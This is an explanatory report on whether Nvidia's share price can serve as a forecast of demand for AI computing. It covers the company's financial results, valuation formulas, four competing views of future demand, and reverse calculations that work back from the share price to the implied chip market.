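# Nvidia's market value and the demand for AI computing

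## Nvidia's business and what its market value measures

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the AI chips that developers use to train and run generative AI models. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic these models require. Nvidia calls its chips graphics processing units (GPUs) because it began by selling graphics hardware for personal computers. Data centres now bring in far more revenue than games, at $193.7 billion against $16.0 billion in the year to January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026).

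Investors and commentators often read Nvidia's share price as a forecast of how much computing AI will need, because most large AI projects buy from Nvidia. That reading became harder to defend in late 2026, when Nvidia's market value fell by roughly 40% in two months even though its revenue had doubled in a year. Whether the price can serve as a forecast depends on how chip sales turn into profit and how investors price expected profit.

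### What an AI chip does

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by the network's weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour) and adds up the products. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs needs 16 million multiplications and about as many additions. A language model repeats these calculations for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes or generates.

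This operation is a matrix multiplication. No output of a layer depends on any other output of the same layer, so thousands of small arithmetic units can compute them at the same time. The general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer has far fewer, more powerful cores, which work through varied instructions in sequence. That design suits an operating system but leaves little of the chip's area for bulk multiplication. A GPU gives most of its area to arithmetic units. Graphics needed the same design because drawing a picture means repeating one calculation across millions of pixels, so Nvidia, which made graphics chips for games, already had a suitable product when neural networks took off in the 2010s.

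AI chips carry very fast memory because slow data delivery would leave them waiting. A large model does not fit on one chip, so many chips have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment for this, and it increasingly sells complete racks. Its newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs in one rack. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that buyers now have to weigh memory, networking, power and cooling along with chip speed, since an installation pays off only if its operator keeps the whole system busy.

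Developers use these machines for training and inference. Training is the computation that builds or improves a model. The developer runs text through the network, measures the error in its predictions, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts every weight slightly, repeating the process over trillions of tokens. Training also includes post-training, the later rounds that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Inference is the computation used each time a finished model answers a request or carries out a task. The weights stay fixed, and the computation runs only forwards through the layers.

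By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token and inference takes about two. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, inference will have used as much computation as the training run once the model has processed 30 trillion tokens for its users. The rule is crude because it leaves out the trial runs before the final one, and because post-training includes a good deal of inference.

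The distinction between training and inference matters for a forecast because the money comes from different places. A developer pays for training before the model has earned anything, using investors' funds or profits from another business. Inference grows with use, and a user or advertiser may be paying for it. The same GPU can do either job and, as Blackwood notes, Nvidia does not report separate revenue for each, so its accounts do not show the split.

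### From an order to a profit

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. It has to commit money to suppliers well before it sells the products. Those commitments had reached $390 billion in November 2026, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing. Nvidia records revenue when the goods pass to the customer, even if the customer has not paid yet, so its profit and cash flow can differ widely. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported net income of $59.7 billion but only $21.3 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment. The largest reason was a $22.3 billion rise in customers' unpaid bills.

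Nvidia's latest results cover the third quarter of fiscal 2027 (the year ending in January 2027), which ended on 25 October 2026. Revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Out of every $100 of revenue, about $25 went on the direct cost of making the products, leaving a gross margin of 74.8%. Research, sales and administration took another $8, leaving $67 of operating profit. After tax and some smaller items, $56 remained, which made net income for the quarter $65.3 billion.

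Nvidia owns shares in other companies and counts a rise in their price as profit. These gains added $15.9 billion before tax in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and $7.8 billion in the second, but very little in the third, so reported profit grew only 9% between the second quarter and the third. Without these gains, profit per share rose 21%, from $2.22 to $2.68, in line with sales.

Nvidia began dividing its data-centre revenue by type of buyer only in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, according to Our World in Data's (2026) notes on the figures. Large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which build data centres on the largest scale, accounted for $60.1 billion of third-quarter data-centre revenue, and all other buyers for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary. The second group includes AI cloud companies (newer firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent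 out AI chips), industrial firms and other enterprises.

The second group's purchases rose 195% in a year, but from a low base of about $16 billion. S&P Global (2026) put the second-quarter figures at $48.7 billion for large cloud companies and $40.3 billion for the others, so between July and October the large cloud companies' purchases grew faster, by 23% against 18%. The split is also a limited measure of demand because it shows who bought the chips, and an AI cloud company may rent its chips to a customer in any of the other categories.

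The business also reached this size only recently. The table gives yearly data-centre revenue. The figures for fiscal 2024 to 2026 come from Nvidia's annual report, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, and the fiscal 2023 figure comes from the results Nvidia published in February 2023.

| Fiscal year | Period ends | Data-centre revenue | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
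| 2023 | January 2023 | $15.0 billion | – |
| 2024 | January 2024 | $47.5 billion | +217% |
| 2025 | January 2025 | $115.2 billion | +142% |
| 2026 | January 2026 | $193.7 billion | +68% |
| 2027, first nine months | October 2026 | about $272 billion | +107% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before the end of fiscal 2023. In its latest quarter, Nvidia sold nearly as much to data centres as in all of fiscal 2025. Forecasts that extrapolate from this record rely on less than four years of large sales, and those years include no downturn.

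Nvidia expects revenue of $130.0 billion, give or take 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027. The outlook, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China. The forecast is 12% above third-quarter revenue, but the quarter has an extra week. Weekly sales would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, after two quarters in which revenue grew by 18% and 20%. Nvidia may well be cautious, since its third-quarter revenue was 7% above its forecast of $108.0 billion.

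However, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, raised the company's longer-term forecast of revenue growth, for the year to January 2028, from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If Nvidia hits its target for the current quarter, 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion.

### How expected profit becomes a price

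Market value, or market capitalisation, is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists 24.3 billion shares in February 2026. At that count, a $10 change in the share price changes the market value by $243 billion. The number of shares falls slowly as Nvidia buys some back, so a sudden change in market value comes almost entirely from a change in price.

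Investors use the earnings multiple, which is a company's market value divided by a year's profit. The multiple depends heavily on which year's profit is used. In the same filing, Nvidia valued the shares held by outside investors at about $4.0 trillion in July 2025. That is 33 times its profit for fiscal 2026, which was $120 billion, but only 18 times its profit for the four quarters to October 2026, which was $226 billion. The $226 billion is the profit Nvidia reported for the last quarter of fiscal 2026 plus the profit of the three quarters since.

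Why would anyone pay 18 or 33 years' worth of profit? The standard answer in finance is that a share is a claim on all the profits to come, and that its price is what those profits are worth today. Money due later is worth less than money in hand. If investors require a return of 10% a year, they will pay $100 now for $110 in a year's time. The required yearly return is the discount rate, written r. It consists roughly of the interest on safe government bonds plus an extra return for risk. With Eₜ for the profit that investors expect in year t, the value V is:

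V = E₁/(1+r) + E₂/(1+r)² + E₃/(1+r)³ + … = Σ Eₜ/(1+r)ᵗ

Strictly, the sum should count the cash a company can pay its owners. This cash may be less than profit for a while, as Nvidia's was in the quarter to July.

If profit starts at E next year and then grows at a constant rate g for ever, each term of the sum equals the one before it multiplied by (1+g)/(1+r). As long as g is smaller than r, the terms shrink and the endless series adds up to something very short:

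V = E/(r − g)

The earnings multiple on next year's profit is then 1/(r − g). Take an invented company that investors expect to earn $10 billion next year, with a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5%. Its value is 10/0.05, or $200 billion, a multiple of 20. Small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

| Change in expectations | E | r | g | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 billion | 10% | 5% | $200 billion |
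| Growth one point higher | $10 billion | 10% | 6% | $250 billion |
| Growth one point lower | $10 billion | 10% | 4% | $167 billion |
| Discount rate one point higher | $10 billion | 11% | 5% | $167 billion |
| Next year's profit 10% lower, same growth | $9 billion | 10% | 5% | $180 billion |

Two rows end at the same $167 billion, one because investors expect less growth and the other because they expect the same profits but want a higher return. An outsider who sees only the price cannot tell which has happened. Small changes can also cause a large fall, and the invented company loses 40% of its value if the gap between r and g widens from 5 points to 8.3, with next year's profit unchanged.

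At the starting point in the table, only about a fifth of the $200 billion comes from the first five years of profit. A good quarter therefore adds very little to V by itself, and it moves the price mainly when it changes what investors believe about later years.

The short formula does not currently fit Nvidia, because it requires g to be below r and Nvidia's profit has been doubling yearly. Analysts instead use the long sum, with fast growth for some years and slow growth afterwards, and they have to guess when growth will slow.

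### What can move the price

Nvidia's profit in any future year depends on how much computing capacity the world buys, Nvidia's share of those purchases, and its margin on each sale. The discount rate converts those future profits into a value today. All four can move the share price, but only the amount of computing capacity bought measures demand for AI computing. If Google's customers switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPU, Nvidia loses sales even though AI needs as much computing as before. If memory makers raise their prices, Nvidia's margin shrinks even if its orders don't fall.

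Nvidia's forecast implies that profit will not keep pace with demand. The company expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, and its operating costs to rise to about $11.0 billion. At the midpoints of the forecast ranges, operating profit would be about $82 billion, up from $77.5 billion in the third quarter. But the quarter is a week longer, so average weekly profit would fall by about 2% while weekly sales rose by 4%. News can also move the share price without any change in orders. Wheatley describes a week-long slide in the shares around the resignation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, in November 2026.

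Someone who wants to use Nvidia's market value to forecast AI demand therefore has to infer four unknowns from one number. For example, the drop in Nvidia's value in late 2026 could reflect lower expectations of how much compute AI developers and their customers will buy, or it could come almost entirely from the other three unknowns.

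## Four views of what Nvidia's value says about AI demand

Nvidia's third-quarter revenue, published on 17 November 2026, was about 6% above the $109 billion that analysts had expected. Its own forecast for the next quarter was 4% above the $125 billion they had forecast. The shares had lost more than 36% in the month before and rose only about 2% in after-hours trading (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

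People agree on these figures but disagree about what will happen next. Most people who argue about this publicly hold one of four views. Some hold two, since a person can expect AI to transform the economy and still think Nvidia is a poor way to profit from it.

### Demand is durable

Nvidia's managers are the best-known proponents of this view. Jensen Huang and Colette Kress explained it at length on the August call with analysts (transcript in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026).

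The argument starts from the cost of using AI. Once a company has written ordinary software, serving another user costs almost nothing. But a language model uses compute for every token, so spending on chips rises with use. In Nvidia's August results, Huang summarized this as "compute is revenue".

Agents enlarge the effect. An agent is a program built on a language model that plans a task, calls other software and checks its own work, with little prompting from a person. Huang estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using the model directly, depending on the problem. He also imagined Nvidia's roughly 40,000 employees working alongside 400,000 or 4 million agents that run day and night. Even at the low estimate of 15, ten agents per employee would use 150 times as much compute as one person using a chatbot. Huang offered no measurements for these estimates.

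On this argument, extra chips pay for themselves because the companies that sell AI services have more customers than they can serve. Kress told analysts in August that every cloud company Nvidia supplies was running its Nvidia chips at full capacity, and that customers had signed contracts for more than $2 trillion of cloud services not yet delivered. The figure was $2.5 trillion by the November call, which 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会：算力需求料持续强劲 已启动CEO遴选工作* (2026) gives in Chinese translation.

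Total spending on AI can rise while prices fall, as long as use grows fast enough. Kress said in November that the price of a token had dropped by nearly 60% since May. After a drop that large, use has to grow to more than about 2.5 times its old level for total spending to rise. Kress cited rising GPU rents, even for older models, as a sign that use had grown that much, but this evidence is indirect.

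Finally, a shortage of chips limits how much Nvidia can sell. In August Kress said that customers' own forecasts implied a doubling of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028, but that suppliers could support growth of only about 70%. Nvidia has since raised that forecast to 75%, which management attributes to rising demand and more help from suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $423 billion, so a doubling would mean $846 billion, compared with $740 billion at 75% growth. If the August estimate of demand still holds, customers could cut their plans by an eighth and Nvidia would still sell everything it expects to be able to make.

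Kress repeated the forecast at an investor conference on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). By then Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang, ten days after his resignation. Sina's *英伟达CFO：没有证据表明AI开支正在见顶* (2026) reports that Kress also said there was no evidence that the large cloud companies' AI spending would peak in 2027 or 2028.

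Some outside analysts share Nvidia's confidence. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives told Fortune (2026) that August's results were a "masterpiece quarter" and that the forecast reflected massive demand. But analysts as a group had been more cautious, expecting 44% growth in fiscal 2028 when Nvidia first forecast 70%, Fortune (2026) reported that day.

Nvidia's managers know their order book better than anyone, but they also have the most to gain if others believe in it. A forecast that customers will double their orders is weaker evidence of demand during a shortage, because buyers who expect to receive only part of what they request have a reason to request more.

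### The price is too low if AI progresses fast

Huang's case depends on AI remaining useful, not on it replacing most human work. When an analyst asked how self-improving AI would affect demand, Huang expected demand to "inflect further" but called milestones such as artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) "kind of senseless".

Other people put those milestones at the centre. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was strikingly plausible by 2027. Aschenbrenner complained that Nvidia analysts still thought 2024 might be close to the peak, and went on to found an investment fund on the same outlook. The reasoning runs like this:

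1. Developers have been increasing the compute in their largest training runs about threefold a year, and better algorithms have been adding a gain of similar size. A few more years of both should bring models that can do a skilled person's job at a computer.
2. Developers will set those models to work on AI research itself, which speeds up the algorithms further.
3. An employer who can rent a digital worker will pay for the compute up to roughly the wage it saves. Employers worldwide pay something like $50 trillion a year to their workers. Nvidia's data-centre sales, at the latest quarter's rate, come to about $430 billion a year, less than 1% of that.
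4. Investors who expect chip purchases to level off in a year or two are therefore paying too little for the companies that make the chips.

*Situational Awareness* projected yearly AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Kress said in August that the five biggest cloud companies alone would spend nearly $800 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. That figure includes some spending unrelated to AI, so the comparison is rough, but spending is at least keeping up with a forecast that looked extreme two years ago.

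How would anyone know whether investors already expect all this? Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a test in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. They looked at interest rates instead of share prices. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save now, and borrowers then have to offer more to attract their money. In the standard model the interest rate after inflation, i, is:

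i = ρ + γc

Here ρ is how much people prefer having things sooner, c is the yearly growth in what they consume, and γ is how much they dislike having plenty in one year and little in another. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save, which should also raise rates. Long-term US rates after inflation were below 2% when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that bond investors expected neither growth that fast nor death from AI within decades. They did not say whether the investors or the forecasters were wrong.

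Their test also shows why this view is hard to apply to Nvidia. If investors expect a company to earn $100 billion ten years from now, that profit is worth $39 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. If AI triples the profit but the same boom pushes the discount rate to 20%, the larger profit is worth $48 billion today. The higher rate cancels most of the gain, so a forecaster who was right about AI would have made only a modest return. Chow and colleagues avoided share prices partly for this reason, and partly because the profit might go to companies that ordinary investors can't buy shares in.

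Some people call Nvidia underpriced without making an argument about automation. In *Jensen Huang Said Compute Equals Revenue*, Ehsan reaches a possible market value of $16.5 trillion within two years by multiplying $800 billion of revenue by a 63% profit margin and an earnings multiple of 33. This is the durable-demand view with optimistic numbers. An earnings multiple of 18 on the same profit gives $9 trillion.

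### Spending has run ahead of income

In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described the worry as whether AI services will bring in enough revenue to keep pace with what companies spend on building and running them. *AI's $600B Question* (2024), by the investor David Cahn of Sequoia Capital, had already estimated that end users would have to provide $600 billion a year. Cahn doubled Nvidia's yearly revenue from AI chips, because chips are about half of what a data centre costs to own and run. He then doubled the result, because the companies that buy the computing need a gross margin of their own, which he put at 50%. Nvidia's data-centre business has now reached $430 billion a year, which raises the required revenue to about $1.7 trillion.

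The chips do not have to earn all of that in their first year. A chip bought in 2026 may bring in money until 2030 or later, so buyers can earn much less than Cahn's figure today without being in trouble. But if they buy the same quantity every year, they will eventually need $1.7 trillion in income each year, and more if they buy more.

Some economists doubt that AI is worth nearly that much to its users. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 5%, by the average cost saving on that work, about 15%, to get a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. In Goldman Sachs's *Gen AI* (2024), Jim Covello, then the bank's head of global equity research, asked what problem AI would solve that justified around $1 trillion of spending, and noted that the early internet had replaced expensive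 ways of doing things with cheap ones. Both arguments are now dated. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of tools that predate today's agents, and Kress said in November that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had annualized revenue of $81 billion. That is far more than sceptics in 2024 had in mind, but still about a twentieth of $1.7 trillion.

In the meantime, the large cloud companies cover the difference with profits from their other businesses, while AI developers depend on investors and lenders, and increasingly on Nvidia. Kress expected developers that Nvidia supports with its own balance sheet to provide roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year, and acknowledged that some people would call this "circular financing". The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned in October 2025 that shares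 in AI companies looked expensive and would be exposed if hopes for AI faded. In December 2025 it added that growing links between AI companies and lenders could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans, though it did not forecast a crash.

Because chips last for years, disappointing growth in demand can make orders collapse. For example, a cloud company with 100 units of computing capacity, a fifth of which wears out each year, has to buy 70 units to expand by 50% next year: 50 for growth and 20 for replacement. If it decides to expand by only 10%, it buys 30. Its orders fall by more than half, although its capacity is still growing. Economists call this the accelerator effect, and it is why someone can expect AI use to keep rising and Nvidia's sales to fall.

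### Demand lasts, but the profit moves elsewhere

Warren Buffett argued in a 1999 Fortune article that an industry's growth is a poor guide to which companies will keep the profits, because that depends on how long they can hold off competitors. Cars and aeroplanes changed the world, but most of the companies that built them did badly for their investors.

Jeffrey Emanuel, a software developer and former investment analyst, applied similar reasoning to Nvidia in *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock* (January 2025), though he was enthusiastic about AI. He argued that Nvidia earns very high margins because it has the best links between chips and because most AI programmers write for CUDA, its software, and that high margins attract competitors. Start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq had designed chips that need fewer links. Newer programming tools let the same code run on other makers' chips, which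 weakens CUDA's hold. Nvidia's largest customers were designing their own chips, which TSMC would make as readily as it makes Nvidia's. Emanuel accepted that each of these challenges might fail, but thought Nvidia's share price left little room for even one to succeed.

Since then Nvidia has formed a partnership with Groq and put Groq's design into production as an addition to its own racks. The threat from customers has grown. On the August call the Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked why Nvidia was investing so heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic when both were designing their own chips. He mentioned that OpenAI had just described its Jalapeño chip as better than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Huang replied that such chips serve inference for one cloud or one service, while Nvidia's systems handle every stage of a model's life and run in every cloud. Kerravala (2026) defends Nvidia on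 similar grounds in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, arguing that the chip was never what protected the company and that a rival would have to match the systems, software and supply chain around the chip.

Nvidia could lose profit to companies other than rival chip makers, and memory makers are already taking some of it. Kress said in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise again, and she lowered the forecast for fiscal 2028 gross margin from about 75% to between 72% and 73%. At $740 billion of revenue, each percentage point of margin is worth $7.4 billion of gross profit a year. If competition pushed the margin down to 60%, Nvidia would lose more than $90 billion of gross profit a year, even if it sold as many chips.

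Users might keep most of the gain instead. Nvidia's managers treat the 60% fall in token prices as a source of demand, but it also means that users pay less for the same work. If AI services compete hard enough on price, their suppliers will come under pressure to cut prices too.

### What each view implies up to late 2028

Nvidia has published figures for the first row of the table. The other entries are inferred from the arguments above, because people who hold those views have mostly not given figures.

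| View | AI chips sold, all makers | Price of compute | Nvidia's gross margin | What would embarrass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is durable | Rise as fast as supply until January 2028, then keep rising | Rents hold or rise | 72–73% in fiscal 2028 | Large customers cancel or delay orders |
| AI progresses fast | Rise as fast as factories can make them | Rents climb steeply as buyers compete for chips | Above Nvidia's forecast, unless suppliers take the gain | Rents fall while AI takes over more and more paid work |
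| Spending falls back | Fall in 2027 or 2028 | Rents drop and chips stand idle | Falls sharply as Nvidia discounts unsold stock | Buyers' income catches up and orders keep growing |
| Profit moves elsewhere | Keep rising | Falls as rivals compete | Falls while the whole market grows | Nvidia keeps its share and margin after the shortage ends |

For at least the next year, Nvidia's revenue will be a poor guide to which view is right. Kress expects supply to hold back sales until at least the end of fiscal 2028. Until supply catches up, Nvidia will sell about the same number of chips whether customers want slightly more than it can make or three times as many. Fast AI progress would raise chip rents before it raised Nvidia's sales. The beginning of a slump would also show up in rents first, because a cloud company with idle chips can cut its rents within weeks but may have ordered its next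 chips long ago.

A fall in Nvidia's margin would also do little to distinguish a slump in demand from stronger competition, since people who expect either one predict a lower margin. The two would affect other companies' chips differently. If Google and Amazon install more of their own chips while Nvidia's sales stall, demand for compute has held up and Nvidia has lost market share. If orders for all makers' chips drop together, buyers have run short of money or of reasons to spend.

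The durable-demand view is the easiest to test because Nvidia has attached a date and a number to it. Revenue well under $740 billion in the year to January 2028 would count clearly against it, unless a supplier's failure or new export rules explained the shortfall. The view that spending will fall back is harder to disprove, because its holders can always say the slump is a year away. But if orders had risen for two more years by late 2028 and AI companies were paying their bills out of income, they would need a new argument.

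### The points in dispute

The oldest disagreement is over whether anyone can infer a forecast of AI demand from Nvidia's share price. Chow and colleagues thought share prices too ambiguous for this, but financial commentators do it routinely.

The other open questions are about the world. One is how long developers can keep multiplying the compute they use for training, which Aschenbrenner's case depends on. Another is whether paid use covers the cost of inference. Huang says that tokens are already profitable. Cahn's calculation sets a higher bar, because it requires users to pay enough to support everything the industry has bought, and the industry could fall short of that even if tokens were profitable. How buyers finance the chips, and over how many years they spread the cost, determines how far results could fall short of expectations before orders fell. Another question is who keeps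 the profit, on which Emanuel and Kerravala would give opposite answers even if they agreed on how much compute the world will need.

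## Working out the expected chip market from the share price

The valuation formula turns a forecast of profits into a price. Forecasters can also start from the price and solve for the profits investors expect, which analysts call a reverse valuation. Because Nvidia earns nearly all its profit from AI chips, forecasters can then estimate the yearly spending on chips that those profits imply, the cost of the data centres around the chips, the revenue AI companies would need to cover these costs, and the value their users would have to receive.

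### From a price to what users must receive

In May 2024 Nvidia was worth about $2.3 trillion, or 77 times the $29.8 billion it had earned in its latest financial year. In *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars*, Benjamin Todd (2024), a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked how big the AI chip market would have to become to justify that price. He avoided choosing a discount rate by comparing Nvidia with large American companies, which traded at roughly 25 times profit. If Nvidia was about as risky as they were and would one day grow no faster, its shares would end up on a similar multiple, so its profit had to triple relative to theirs to justify the price.

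If margins stay the same, revenue also has to triple. Nvidia's revenue in that financial year was $61 billion, so these rounded figures reproduce Todd's result of an AI chip market above about $180 billion a year. He then assumed average growth, which takes the market to around $200 billion by 2027. The remaining steps add the costs and profits of everyone between the chip maker and the user.

| Step | Assumption | Yearly amount |
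|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | Nvidia's multiple falls to an ordinary level, margins stay the same | $200 billion |
| Cost of running the chips in data centres | Other hardware and electricity add 80% | $360 billion |
| Costs of the AI companies that rent them | Labour adds at least 40% | about $500 billion |
| Revenue the AI companies need | They earn normal profit margins | $800 billion |
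| Value users receive | AI companies capture a quarter of it | about $3.2 trillion |

The first four rows multiply chip spending by four, the same factor that Cahn used. The last row is the weakest. In a comment on the post, Wayne Chang objected that it inflated the headline figure fourfold, and that forecasters can compare sales with the growth of earlier industries but have nothing to compare "consumer value" with. Todd admitted he had been unsure whether to go beyond revenue, but he had wanted a figure on the scale of a whole economy because his intended readers argue about how much human work AI will automate.

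If chips last four years, a buyer who spends $100 billion on them has to earn at least $25 billion a year from them, plus the running costs. Todd concluded that AI revenue would have to reach the level in the table before 2028. He thought it made sense for chip spending to run a couple of years ahead of revenue, but wrote that a crash in spending would not be surprising if the revenue did not come.

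### How the earlier sums turned out

Fortune did similar calculations with a stated rate of return. Fortune (2024) calculated that for an investor who bought shares in February 2024, when Nvidia was worth $1.66 trillion, to earn 10% a year, the company would have to be worth $4.33 trillion by 2034. At 25 times earnings, that required $173 billion of profit, or profit growth of 18.9% a year for ten years. Fortune (2025) repeated the calculation in August 2025 with a target of $8.88 trillion after seven years. It assumed the multiple would fall from 51 to 30, which required $293 billion of profit. Nvidia would have to add an average of $26 billion of profit a year, faster than Microsoft or Alphabet had managed in their recent boom years.

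Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, solved for revenue in *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, written in late 2025. He prefers revenue because accounting choices affect it less than profit and because he can compare it with the size of a whole market. His figures follow from this formula:

V = R × (1+g) × m × (1 − g/ROE) / (r − g)

R is revenue and m is the net margin, so R × m is profit. ROE is the return on equity, the profit a company makes on each dollar its owners have invested or left in the business. A company that earns 64% on new money and wants to grow by 4% a year has to reinvest 4/64 of its profit, about 6%, and can pay out the rest. With V at $5 trillion, a discount rate of 9%, growth of 4% and Nvidia's net margin of 53%, R is $483 billion.

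That revenue would be enough only if Nvidia already had it. If Nvidia needs five years to reach it and pays shareholders 2% of its value in cash each year, shareholders who want a 9% return need the other 7% from a rising share price. Nvidia would then have to be worth $7 trillion after five years, and the required revenue would grow to $678 billion. A few weeks later Nvidia was worth $4.3 trillion, which required revenue of about $590 billion by 2030. Damodaran tests whether a target like this is possible, then plausible, then probable. He thought Nvidia's was possible and plausible but doubted that it was probable, because competition would put pressure on growth and margins.

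| Date of the sum | What Nvidia's price required | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024, Fortune | $173 billion of profit by 2034 | $226 billion in the four quarters to October 2026 |
| May 2024, Todd | A chip market of $180 billion, then about $200 billion by 2027 | Nvidia alone sold $193.7 billion to data centres in fiscal 2026 |
| August 2025, Fortune | $293 billion of profit by 2032 | $261 billion a year at the latest quarter's pace |
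| Late 2025, Damodaran | $590 billion of revenue by 2030 | $463 billion a year at the latest quarter's pace |

Nvidia has met the first two targets years early and is well on the way to the other two. All four calculations underestimated how fast demand would grow. Because they all concern one company in one boom, they are not four separate tests.

Calculations from the share price proved more accurate than analysts' forecasts at the time. Chang had suggested starting from analysts' estimates, which put Nvidia's total revenue for fiscal 2026 at $138 billion, but warned that analysts tend to be optimistic. Todd replied that he trusted prices more than analysts. Nvidia's data-centre sales alone were 40% higher than the analysts' estimate of total revenue, and close to the level Todd had inferred from the share price.

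Nvidia's market value has risen by only about 45% since May 2024, while its yearly profit has grown more than sevenfold. Buyers paid 77 times a year's profit in 2024, when they could not be sure of that growth, but in December 2026, after it has happened, they pay only about 13 times the latest quarter's annualized profit. Either they expect profits to stop growing or fall, or they want a much higher return for the risk.

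### Counting chips instead of dollars

People who forecast AI progress usually care more about the number of chips than their price. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In its compute forecast, Romeo Dean projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25 times a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

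A writer on the forum LessWrong then asked whether Nvidia's price was consistent with that. For 2027, the writer took analysts' forecast of $250 billion of Nvidia sales, assumed that 92% of it would come from GPUs at $18,000 each, and gave Nvidia 80% of the world market:

$250 billion × 0.92 ÷ $18,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 16 million chips

The price of $18,000 allowed for a fall from the H100's $25,000. Dean's growth rate implies about 44 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and therefore about 56 million new ones in 2027, more than three times as many as the analysts' forecast revenue would pay for. The writer found the two forecasts hard, though not impossible, to reconcile, and said that Kokotajlo ought to buy Nvidia shares.

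Since then the gap has mostly closed. If Nvidia reaches its forecast revenue of about $740 billion for fiscal 2028, which covers nearly all of calendar 2027, the same calculation gives 47 million chips. The revenue figure is still a forecast, and the price and market share used in the calculation are guesses from 2025. Newer chips also deliver more computation per dollar than an H100, so the number of H100-equivalents could be higher. On present evidence, however, Dean's compute forecast was more accurate than the analysts' revenue forecast.

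For later years the writer had no analysts to rely on, and ran the valuation backwards instead. The method was to fix a discount rate and a long-run growth rate, then adjust the growth of Nvidia's cash flow until the sum matched its market value. Converting cash into chips needed more assumptions:

| Assumption | Fewest chips | Most chips |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 10% | 13% |
| Growth in cash flow, 2025–2029 | 15% a year | 28% a year |
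| Growth after 2035 | 4% a year | 2% a year |
| Nvidia's margin | Stays as it was | Falls to that of an ordinary supplier by 2035 |
| Price of a GPU | No change | Falls 30% a year |
| Nvidia's market share | Stays at 90% | Falls to 20% by 2035 |
| **Chips produced in 2030** | 15 million | 250 million |
| **Chips produced in 2035** | 30 million | 30 billion |

The upper figure for 2035 is more than three chips for every person alive. Most of the range comes from the rows for chip prices and Nvidia's market share, which have little to do with what investors think Nvidia is worth. If prices fall by 30% a year for ten years, they end at under 3% of their starting level, so each dollar buys 35 times as many chips. If Nvidia's share falls from 90% to 20%, the world market is 4.5 times as large for the same Nvidia sales. Together, these two changes multiply the number of chips by nearly 160.

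At one extreme, Nvidia continues to dominate the market and earns a great deal from few chips. At the other, rivals copy its products and it earns the same amount from a small share of a huge market. The writer concluded that predicting concrete outcomes from share prices does not work very well. That seems right for chip counts ten years ahead, but the range for 2030 is far narrower, and independent evidence on chip prices and market share could narrow it further.

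### The sum for December 2026

During trading on 4 December, Nvidia's shares were down 9.14% at $136.81, which valued the company at $3.30 trillion, according to *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), a market bulletin from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that the shares closed down 7.81%, which implies a closing price of about $138.80 and a market value of about $3.35 trillion.

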